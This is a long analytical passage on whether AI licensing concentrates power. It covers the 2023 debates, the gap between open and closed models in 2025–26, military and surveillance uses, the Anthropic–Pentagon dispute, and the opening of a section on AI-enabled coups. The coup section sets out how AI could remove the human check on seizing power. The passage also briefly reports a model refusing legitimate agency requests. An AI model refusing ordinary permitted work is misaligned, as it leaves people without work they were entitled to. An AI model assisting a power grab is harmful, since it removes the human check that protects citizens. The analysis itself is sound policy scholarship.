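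Howard's warning applies only if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. If AI turns out to be merely a significant technology, he wrote, the proposed rules would at worst be unnecessary and let a few firms capture a valuable market, which "we can live with". This is a fair reply to a proposal about extreme dangers, but it makes his danger at least as speculative as those in the proposal. He also argued against hurrying by citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1 per cent. If that forecast is right, the concentration of power he feared is probably decades away too. He would answer that bad rules are hard to remove once somebody profits from them. He borrowed the example of leaded petrol, which stayed in use for decades.

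Howard said in a footnote that he had not seen the problem mentioned or addressed anywhere, but others had already raised it. Brundage and colleagues had warned in 2018 about depending on technology giants for protection, and Hendrycks and colleagues had described the danger of reserving AI for a trusted minority a month before his essay. Howard added an account, with steps that can each be checked, of how a safety rule might produce a struggle for power.

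### Testing the steps

The claim that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model is almost certainly true, but both sides can use it. Howard accepted that nobody can ever guarantee an open model is safe, because anyone can train it further for a new purpose. A supporter of restriction can conclude from the same claim that developers should keep the weights of dangerous models private.

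Howard's inference also depends on the word "guarantee". A regulator who wants to reduce misuse rather than eliminate it has options between published weights and a chat window. Developers can let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) without handing over the weights, or give outside researchers more access than the public gets. Howard noted that in July 2023 companies offered fine-tuning only on older, weaker models, and that OpenAI planned to offer some for GPT-4. He thought this would still leave customers more than a year behind and unable to customise a model fully. The gap between insiders and customers is therefore real, but its size depends partly on how much access developers choose to give.

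It is much harder to establish that the insiders' advantage grows. Howard pointed out that Google had used AI to save energy in its data centres and to design better neural networks, and that developers were using the output of models to train new ones. These examples show that AI helps people build AI, but not that the help compounds faster than rivals can copy the results. *AGI and World Government*, a later analysis from Forethought, argues that how much power a leading project could gain depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts, and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. It treats all three as unknown but does not rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated advance. A company that buys its chips from someone else is more vulnerable than a self-sufficient one. Howard had noticed this too, observing that Google made its own AI chips and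 ran its own data centres.

Howard's essay contains a tension on licensing. He wrote that the proposals would leave the frontier to a small number of companies, but he also estimated that a company could join them for about $100 million, and that hundreds of companies could still afford to train a model if the cost rose above $1 billion. Most governments could also pay $100 million. By the end of the essay, the "haves" include organised crime and anyone who downloads stolen weights from a hidden website, a group too large to be called an elite.

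One version of the claim avoids the contradiction. In it, only people rich enough to train their own models or ruthless enough to steal them get unrestricted access, while the law-abiding public has only a filtered service. This requires the thieves to keep the stolen models to themselves. Those who leaked Meta's LLaMA shared it publicly, but a spy agency would not, so the outcome depends on who steals the model.

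Howard's prediction that ambitious people will seek posts in the few organisations with full models is plausible, but such people also seek posts in armies and central banks. Countries respond with rules about appointments, terms of office and who must approve a decision. The prediction is most worrying where nothing comparable limits what a company's leaders may do with their own model. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, but he returned within days and five of the six board members lost their seats. The episode showed that control of a leading developer could change hands in a week with no public body involved, though not that anyone in the dispute wanted to abuse the models. Lawfare, an American legal publication, took it as evidence of the limits of self-regulation.

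### What the other critics meant by power

In June, a few weeks before Howard's essay, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) attacked licensing mainly on practical grounds in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They observed that a malicious developer can ignore the licensing requirement. A government would have to monitor data centres to find unlicensed training, and this would get harder as training got cheaper.

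Kapoor and Narayanan noted that the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving roughly every 15 months. If language models followed the same trend, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 million a little over four years later. They also estimated that it would cost less than $1 million to train Falcon, then one of the most capable open models. Its developers had used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the hourly rents Kapoor and Narayanan quoted, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so their estimate requires a price near the bottom of the range or a bulk discount. The difference matters little to their argument, because thousands of organisations could afford even the higher sum. They concluded that licensing would restrict access to any given level of capability for "a few years"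 at most.

They also objected that licensing would reduce the number of companies able to build the best models. Three of the five dangers they saw in this concern power. A few providers would decide what people may say in conversations with AI, their chatbots might shift opinions on a massive scale, and their lobbyists could dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders. These three dangers involve influence over culture and policy, which falls well short of taking over a country. The other two were that one security flaw could affect thousands of applications, and that the same hiring software could reject a candidate everywhere.

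However, if exclusive access to a capability lasts only a few years, so does the power that comes from it. Kapoor and Narayanan's two objections are compatible if each new generation of models renews the incumbents' lead before the previous generation's capabilities have spread. Even a short lead could matter if whoever held it used it to do something irreversible.

The complaints that licensing would fail and that it would concentrate power are also compatible if licensing needs heavy enforcement to work. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that, unless every capable developer complied voluntarily, only a government with extraordinary powers could make licensing work. According to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a pro-market think tank, warned of "Orwellian" surveillance and doubted that China would follow the same rules.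 Howard argued that people could train a model by pooling ordinary gaming computers over the internet, so effective control would mean monitoring personal computers too. On this view, licensing would fail to contain models unless it was strict enough to increase the power of the state as well as that of the licensed firms. This problem is worst for rules that try to stop every dangerous model. A rule that covers only the largest training runs needs far less surveillance but misses more dangerous models.

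Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, issued in October, put the point about power more mildly. It warned that hasty and badly chosen rules can concentrate power and so "hurt competition and innovation". The concern was markets, much as it was for the AI Now Institute, whose co-director Amba Kak signed the statement. It accepted that malicious people can abuse open models but said the same was true of proprietary ones, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer.

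The more than 1,800 signatories included the security expert Bruce Schneier, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, Narayanan, and government ministers from France and Taiwan. They also included people from Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, companies with a commercial interest in open models. The frontier AI proposals came from people who had worked for companies that sold closed models, so both sides had an interest in the outcome. The signatories said they held different views on how developers should release open models, so their agreement is evidence of broad unease about closed control, but not of support for publishing every model.

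Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, came closest to raising the fear that someone could use AI to seize the state. He published his 10,000-word essay "My techno-optimism" in late November in response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, by the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023), quoted much of the essay that week. In the quoted passages, Buterin objected to plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that the group will use it wisely.

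Buterin's reason was that AI could reduce the number of people needed to hold power. OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he feared that the same kind of technology would let a political elite of 500 people, or even a five-person board, control an entire country. This danger does not depend on licensing, because an unlicensed government could use the technology in the same way. But putting all advanced AI under one body would create the small group he was worried about. One such proposal was a multinational consortium with a monopoly on developing general AI, which he thought could become a minimal world government.

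Buterin had run nine polls on Twitter asking people to choose between a ten-year delay for everyone and a ten-year monopoly on advanced AI for a single organisation. The organisation varied between polls, from companies to governments and multinational bodies. A majority preferred delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them. Nielsen pointed out the obvious bias, that people who follow the founder of a decentralised currency will dislike central control. The polls also didn't offer open release as an option, so although they are evidence against monopoly, they don't show support for openness.

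Buterin did not believe that simply having many rival AI systems would solve the problem. Trying to keep Ethereum diverse had led him to think such a balance is unstable, and he expected that a self-improving AI system could pull ahead of the rest. Nielsen agreed that information markets often have one winner. Buterin preferred to speed up technologies that favour defence, so that people would need less protection from a central authority. Nielsen found this attractive but incomplete. He wrote that if there are cheap ways to destroy civilisation of the kind Bostrom described, better defences may not be enough, and the only safe course may be never to discover those methods.

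By January 2025 Buterin had himself moved some way towards central control. ChainCatcher (2025), a cryptocurrency news site, reported that he now backed legal liability for those who use, deploy and develop AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" built into computing hardware that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent. Such a pause would apply to everyone instead of favouring licensed developers, but somebody would have to control the mechanism.

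### Three replies

A defender of licensing can point out that AI development was already concentrated without it. Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at perhaps $100 million, and all the leading models he named came from large companies. *All Watched Over* (2026), a later essay on the economics of large models, argues that progress through ever more computing power, data and electricity favours the few who can pay for huge data centres, so concentration of power could be the "default path". A country that rejects licensing would still have this problem. The objection that licensing concentrates power as a side effect must therefore be about how much concentration a rule adds, and Howard did not try to separate that from the concentration that costs would have caused anyway.

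He could answer that published weights overcome the cost, since one company pays for the training and everybody benefits. This is true of the finished model, but the public gets a strong model only as long as some rich organisation chooses to publish one.

Published weights are also available to the people Howard worried about. A secret police force can download a model as easily as a human rights group can, and will usually have more computers to run it on. A large firm can combine it with data that nobody else has. Howard replied that most people are not malicious and that experts everywhere could use open models to find and fix threats. That is a reasonable hope in computer security, where a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it. It is less convincing against a government that controls the courts, because understanding how its surveillance works does not stop it. Nielsen made the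 related point that anyone may modify an open-source browser, but only a tiny fraction of people have the skill and resources to do it, so most control stays with those who make the tools.

The remaining reply is that regulation can check companies that nobody checked before. Howard feared that developers would know far more about their models than the governments supervising them. Reporting and inspection can narrow that gap. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (November 2023) recommended reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under government oversight, which would let officials verify companies' claims without drastically expanding the government's own capacity.

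This reply is a better defence of oversight than of licensing. The Stanford brief recommended audits while warning that a single AI super-regulator could duplicate or contradict the work of existing agencies. A government can inspect a developer without forbidding others to compete with it. Unlike an audit, licensing can stop a project before it starts, but the agency must be competent enough to use that power well. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined whether the United States could approve frontier models as it approves drugs. They found that a simple copy of the drug system would fit badly, partly because the product is hard to define and partly because the risks are too uncertain for ordinary probability estimates. An agency in that position would have to rely on the companies' expertise, and Anderljung and colleagues had acknowledged that such reliance makes capture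 more likely.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The disagreement is partly about quantities, so an example may make it clearer. The numbers below are invented and are not estimates of real risks.

Suppose a million people can use a dangerous model without restrictions, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. Suppose also that five developers have the model, and each has a 2 per cent chance of abusing its power over the same period. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent.

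Even if restricting access prevented every attack by an outsider, which is a generous assumption, it could make abuse by the holders more likely. Exclusive control is worth more than shared control, so it may tempt the holders or attract worse people to run them, as Howard predicted. If each holder's chance of abuse doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, the chance that at least one of the five abuses its control rises to 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18 per cent.

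Restriction has removed a 63 per cent chance of at least one attack and added about 9 percentage points to the chance of an abuse of power. This is clearly worthwhile if the two harms are equally bad, but restriction does more harm than good if an abuse of power is more than about seven times as bad as an attack (63 divided by 9). The table shows how this break-even point changes. Its last column assumes a weaker filter that only halves each user's chance of attempting an attack, which leaves a 39 per cent chance of at least one.

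| Effect of exclusivity on each holder's chance of abuse | Chance of at least one abuse | Restriction does net harm if abuse is worse than an attack by more than this factor | The same, with the leaky filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (stays at 2%) | 10% | Never | Never |
| Rises by a tenth (2.2%) | 11% | 69 | 26 |
| Doubles (4%) | 18% | 7 | 2.7 |
| Rises fivefold (10%) | 41% | 2 | 0.8 |

The severity of each harm matters as much as its probability. An "attack" might be a fraud that costs a few thousand dollars or a pandemic that kills millions, and an "abuse" might be a company spying on a competitor or a dictatorship that lasts for centuries. Even if two people agree on every probability, one who imagines a pandemic and corporate spying will favour restriction, while one who imagines a fraud and a centuries-long dictatorship will oppose it.

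Most attempted attacks also fail. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the chance of at least one successful attack falls from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. With doubled temptation and a perfect filter, restriction would then do net harm if an abuse of power were at least one-eighth as bad as a successful attack. But attempts to abuse power can fail too, so a fair comparison must count success the same way for both.

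If ten holders each have a 2 per cent chance of abusing their access, the chance of at least one abuse is 18 per cent, the same as for five holders if greater temptation doubles each one's chance to 4 per cent. Adding competitors therefore does not make abuse less likely unless competition changes how they behave. It may still make abuse less damaging, because the other holders can resist the abuser. Howard's case relies on that resistance, but Buterin's doubts about a stable balance are a reason to question it.

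Nobody has a good estimate of how strongly exclusive access tempts people to abuse it. Nielsen was puzzled that Apple, Google and Microsoft don't behave much worse, since they see more of his life than East Germany's secret police saw of its citizens' lives. The usual explanations are that these companies have no prisons and that customers can leave, but he found these unconvincing in many ways. The companies' record is some evidence that companies with great power over information do not routinely turn it against the public, but it is poor evidence about how a government, which has prisons, or a company with a much larger lead would behave.

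### What 2025 and 2026 add

The growing advantage Howard described should widen the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones. In July 2023 he judged that the best open models were about as good as cheaper, second-tier commercial models and worse than GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has since measured the gap by combining many tests into one index and comparing the dates on which closed and open models reached similar scores. In an analysis dated 29 May in its *Open-weight models*, it estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

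In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gap at three months. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change since then as a slight widening. A compounding advantage would widen the gap, but a one-month change is weak evidence of one. The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with a plausible range from 148 to 159. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same week, scored 159.4, with a range from 156 to 167. The ranges overlap, although the best estimates are almost 8 points apart.

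The gap looks larger in points than four months suggests. Epoch compares its average of 8 points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Using a different index, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that by June the open model GLM-5.2 had scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model had reached 60. The lag in months therefore measures how long ago a closed model reached the open models' current level, but it does not predict when open models will catch up with the current leader.

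The lag also varies with the task. On Epoch's test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, open models trailed by about seven months. If their developers tune them to well-known tests, they may be further behind on unfamiliar work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the analyst firm SemiAnalysis were more impressed by practical results. They thought two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, whereas nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025 for economically valuable work.

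This record does not support the idea that the public has only narrow access to AI while insiders get far ahead. But the United States did not adopt the licensing that Howard opposed, and developers were free to publish, so the record does not show what licensing would have done. The four-month gap also covers only models that outsiders can test. Epoch's table lists one Google DeepMind system, the AI co-mathematician, as unreleased and gives it no score, and the strongest models that developers held back or restricted in 2026 may have been further ahead than the average suggests.

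Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction about falling costs has held up well. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than a quarter of its estimate for GPT-4. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148, against 126 for the original GPT-4. Some of that saving may come from distillation, which means training on the output of stronger closed models. If so, open developers partly depend on the developers they are trying to catch up with. Kimi K2.5's training computation was also about one-seventeenth of the 10²⁶ operations that the 2023 Executive Order set as its reporting threshold. A licence requirement at that level would not have shut out Moonshot or stopped it from publishing the model's weights. A lower threshold might have done both, at least for a developer within the regulator's reach.

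If open developers reach a dangerous level of capability four months after the leading developers and publish the weights, keeping the leading models closed gives regulators only about four months to prepare for terrorists using that capability. A lag this short should reassure someone worried about tyranny only if a lead of a few months is too short to seize power.

The leading open models in Epoch's table come from companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, not from the pooled gaming computers that Howard had imagined. Alibaba publishes the weights of some models but sells others, including Qwen3-Max, only as a service. Public access to a model nearly as good as the best therefore depends on business decisions by a few firms, several of them in China.

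Openness does least to reduce the advantage of having more computing power. Someone who downloads a model for free can run a few copies of it, while the owner of a large data centre can run a vast number at once. Howard warned of a feudal future in which computing power would be the most valuable commodity and "an elite few" would own it. Epoch found that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4.

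## Governments as users: surveillance and military AI, 2024 to 2026

In 2023, critics argued mostly about who would hold the best models. A state can buy, download or train good models under almost any rule, so how it uses them is a separate problem. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Meredith Whittaker of Signal, the encrypted messaging service, argued that the policy debate had neglected this problem. In their view, a fixation on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had "occluded" what armed forces were already doing with AI in intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance.

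Their argument is based on the use of personal data. Companies train foundation models partly on personal data that they scrape from the web or buy from data brokers. Intelligence services can use the same data to identify and locate people, so a commercial model trained on it could link the data trade to a military target list. Developers have no reliable way to remove personal data from a trained model, and attackers can sometimes extract it by querying the model, without access to the weights. Khlaaf and colleagues concluded that governments may have to keep both military AI and personal data entirely separate from commercial models.

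Their strongest evidence concerned Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three targeting systems used by the Israeli army. They attributed many civilian deaths in Gaza to the use of these systems but acknowledged that none is a foundation model. Their evidence about foundation models came mainly from companies' sales efforts. Microsoft had pitched OpenAI's image generator to the Pentagon as a way to help computers interpret the battlefield, and a contractor called Primer Technologies advertised a platform that writes targeting reports from public sources. They also cited simulations in which off-the-shelf models often chose to escalate a conflict. As of October 2024, this evidence showed that militaries would act on error-prone software and that companies wanted to sell them general-purpose models, but not that such a model had selected anyone as a target.

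Critics of the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 were right that it covered almost no existing model and so missed the ones that militaries were trying out. But a lower threshold would have helped less than they implied, because developers had to report and their military customers did not. The critics also went too far in calling debates about publishing weights futile on the grounds that attackers can extract data and parameters through an ordinary interface. Recovering some training data or part of a model is much less useful than having the whole model.

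Much of the paper is about foreign adversaries who might exploit Americans' data. Only the last of its five recommendations deals mainly with a government's power over its own citizens. The paper warns there that officials could avoid needing a warrant by buying data from brokers, then train a model on the data and automate coercive decisions. This is top-down misuse, and Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over a similar issue a year later.

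### Who was supposed to deal with military AI

Khlaaf and colleagues' claim that worry about pathogens occluded worry about military AI implies that governments would have done more about military AI if they had thought less about pathogens. The paper did not measure attention, and events in 2023 count against the strong version of the claim. The Netherlands hosted a summit on military AI in February. On 1 November, as the Bletchley summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that about 30 other states had joined an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December. Diplomats and defence ministries were working on the subject, but they were not the audience that read proposals about frontier AI.

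The weaker version of the claim is better supported. The military meetings covered weapons and the laws of war, and the frontier AI proposals covered general-purpose models used by outsiders. There was little in either about a ministry using a general-purpose model to sift through its own citizens' records.

The Bletchley Declaration, for example, presented governments as regulators of AI and as beneficiaries of it in public services such as health and education. It referred to human rights and privacy in general terms but did not mention armed forces or surveillance. President Biden's order of the same week explicitly left AI in national security systems to a separate memorandum. He signed that memorandum in October 2024, the month *Mind the Gap* appeared, and an accompanying framework barred agencies from, for example, tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights.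 The administration therefore did address the danger, but through executive policy, which a later president can change.

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. The exemption exists mainly because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Because it covers only exclusive use, a developer that sells a general-purpose model to the public still has duties under the Act if an army also buys it, and a surveillance system comes back within the Act's scope when the police use it for ordinary law enforcement. But the developer's duties, which concern matters such as documentation, testing and security, do not limit what a defence ministry may ask the model to do, and the government that claims a national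 security purpose often also decides who may know about it.

### What Anthropic refused

Because so little AI-specific law covered state use, a supplier's contract could matter a great deal. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin described the Pentagon's later dealings with Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a special version called Claude Gov. Its usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon still awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July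 2025.

That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

On weapons, it argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. A better model might remove that objection. On surveillance, it thought Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, but it also objected that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". A promise to obey the law does not answer the second objection, because if the law lets an agency buy records of where people go and what they read, and only the cost of analysing them has protected most people so far, cheaper analysis removes that protection without anyone breaking the law.

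In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei called for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies, a danger his 2023 Senate testimony had left out. But that same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said that if it still refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Treating the company as a danger is hard to reconcile with treating it as indispensable.

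Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the department's risk assessment, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and said they were "very close".

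### The government's case

Trump and Hegseth both based their case on the fact that voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed what it described as the only outside brief on the government's side. It argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor who can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything.

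This is a serious argument about power concentration. If suppliers may choose which lawful missions their products serve, private executives make part of a country's defence policy. Amodei's two exceptions may appeal to people who would strongly object if another executive used the same leverage to hinder a war he disliked or to win favours for his company. Public rules also cover both subjects. The Constitution and several statutes limit surveillance, and a Pentagon directive requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Anyone who finds these rules too weak can ask Congress to strengthen them.

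Michael gave two examples of the operational risk. He said that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to that operation. The first example still has some force, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier to answer the phone, even if the supplier offered the call as a concession.

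Amodei accepted that the military, not private firms, makes operational decisions. He said his exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. A stronger reply is that the government's argument justifies switching to another supplier, which Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do. Lin made the same point when she suspended the measures in March. She wrote that the department could simply stop using Claude if it was worried about the chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors.

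The appeal to elected officials also has to include Congress. One of the statutes Hegseth used requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical notices without this information.

### Two statutes, two results

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The laws use similar words, but the differences in wording determined the outcomes of the cases.

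| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
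| Ruling | Designation unlawful (27 August) | Designation upheld, 2–1 (25 September) |
| Position in late November 2026 | Designation blocked | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In California, Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, denied it due process and misapplied section 3252. She read that section as aimed at covert sabotage, not at suppliers who openly insist on contract terms. She relied partly on the fact that Anthropic cannot alter Claude, shut it down or see what users type once it is running on a military system. Michael had first warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation, but the government later dropped this claim and argued that Anthropic might corrupt a future version. Government lawyers also conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning military contractors from all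 commercial dealings with the company.

The Washington court sided with the government on the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates the product's design and operation by training Claude to decline certain tasks. He held that section 4713 does not always require a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant to the definition of a supply chain risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a reprint of an American news story, quotes her as writing that the law does not treat a contractor's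 "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk.

The two rulings conflict less on the facts than in tone. Anthropic cannot change a copy of Claude that the Pentagon already has, but it trains the next version. Trained refusals can also hinder the government's work without any malice on Anthropic's part. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it in operations, and Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why those tests would miss a hidden change.

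The Washington court had let the second designation stand while it considered the case. In April it weighed the financial risk to "a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) records. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted two days later that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. For now the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work. The September ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. In April, while the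 lawsuits were under way, the White House had been discussing cooperation on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. (The 2026 orders on access to Anthropic's models were a separate matter.)

### A supplier's veto

Anthropic had much less power over the Pentagon than Hegseth implied when he spoke of a veto. Its two prohibitions were contractual promises that it could not enforce technically, and it could not directly see what the department did with Claude. The Pentagon also had a replacement available, since OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", according to an internal memo that The Information published.

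A supplier's refusal is effective only if the supplier is hard to replace. If several companies sell comparable models, a government can go to the most compliant one. A single dominant developer could refuse effectively, but it would have the unaccountable power that worried Howard and Buterin. This complicates the side-effect charge. Licensing that leaves only a few developers would make each of them better able to resist a government that wanted to abuse their models, but it would also leave that government fewer companies to coerce.

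The government's power over the company was much greater. Anthropic feared that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it, and some government contractors began looking for ways to drop Claude. A court suspended the measures after four weeks, which is quick for a lawsuit but still long enough for a company to lose customers. The other designation has remained in force. A smaller developer might have signed on 27 February to avoid such losses.

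None of this was an attempt to seize power illegitimately. An elected administration wanted a tool for uses that it said would be lawful, and it defended itself in court when Anthropic sued. A judge found that it had broken the law by punishing a critic, which is an abuse of power. But even lawful use can entrench a government. If officials can easily track every opposition organiser using legally purchased data, they may weaken the people who could replace them at the next election, and courts might have no grounds to intervene.

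An "all lawful uses" clause forbids a coup on paper, but in practice somebody has to notice that an order is unlawful and refuse it. An army officer can do that, but an AI system that replaces human soldiers and officials might refuse only if its developer had trained it to. Such training would work even on a classified network that the developer cannot see, so it could be a stronger safeguard than anything in Anthropic's contract. But the Washington majority counted built-in restrictions of this kind as manipulation. Katsas wrote about national security functions that the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary", and a later court might treat a refusal to help overthrow the Constitution differently, a question that neither court had to decide.

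## How a small group could take power with advanced AI

Nobody can take over a country alone. People have to hold the radio station and arrest the ministers, and afterwards thousands of others have to collect taxes and keep the power stations running. Their ability to refuse, as when an officer refuses an unlawful order, has long been a check on power. If AI could do all of these jobs, whoever controlled it might no longer need anyone else's agreement.

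### The check that people provide

*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview with a researcher at Forethought, describes two main kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers use troops to remove the government abruptly. In an executive coup, also called a self-coup, the head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law until nobody can stop him. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. The process was slow and at times went backwards. At one point the president's opponents jailed him, but he got out and won re-election.

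A military coup does not need the support of most of the army. Davidson relies on *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting each other and to be on the winning side. The plotters therefore try to convince every unit that the others have already accepted the new government. They may capture a radio station and announce, without exaggerating, that senior generals support them. Or they may gather the top commanders and declare that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the rest support it. A tenth of the army can win this way even if most of the others prefer the old government, because they cannot safely find out what their colleagues think.

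Holding on to power takes more people than seizing it. After one military coup in Ghana, dissatisfaction was so widespread that the soldiers eventually handed the country back to a more democratic government. Davidson argues that this happened because soldiers are part of the society they are trying to rule, and the country did not work without everyone else's cooperation.

Dean Ball extends the point to the state's income in *These Parchment Barriers*. Ball works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, though he wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He argues that governments have always relied on soldiers, police and officials to maintain their monopoly on force, and have paid them by taxing the work of people who had to be willing to pay. If machines can do the policing and data centres can supply the revenue, he argues, rulers could do without the cooperation that gave ordinary people some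 influence. Buterin had a similar fear in 2023, when he imagined 500 people running a country.

A plot can be much more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plot needs 100 people and each has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent. If AI reduces the number of people to five, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Real conspirators watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. Fear can keep a large group silent, and one defection can set off many more. But fewer people have the chance to refuse if the plot needs fewer of them.

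### AI in place of supporters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed account of how AI might remove this check. It concerns AI systems that do not exist yet, which would surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, planning and hacking, and could control robots able to replace soldiers. *AI-Enabled Coups* reported in April 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI might plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

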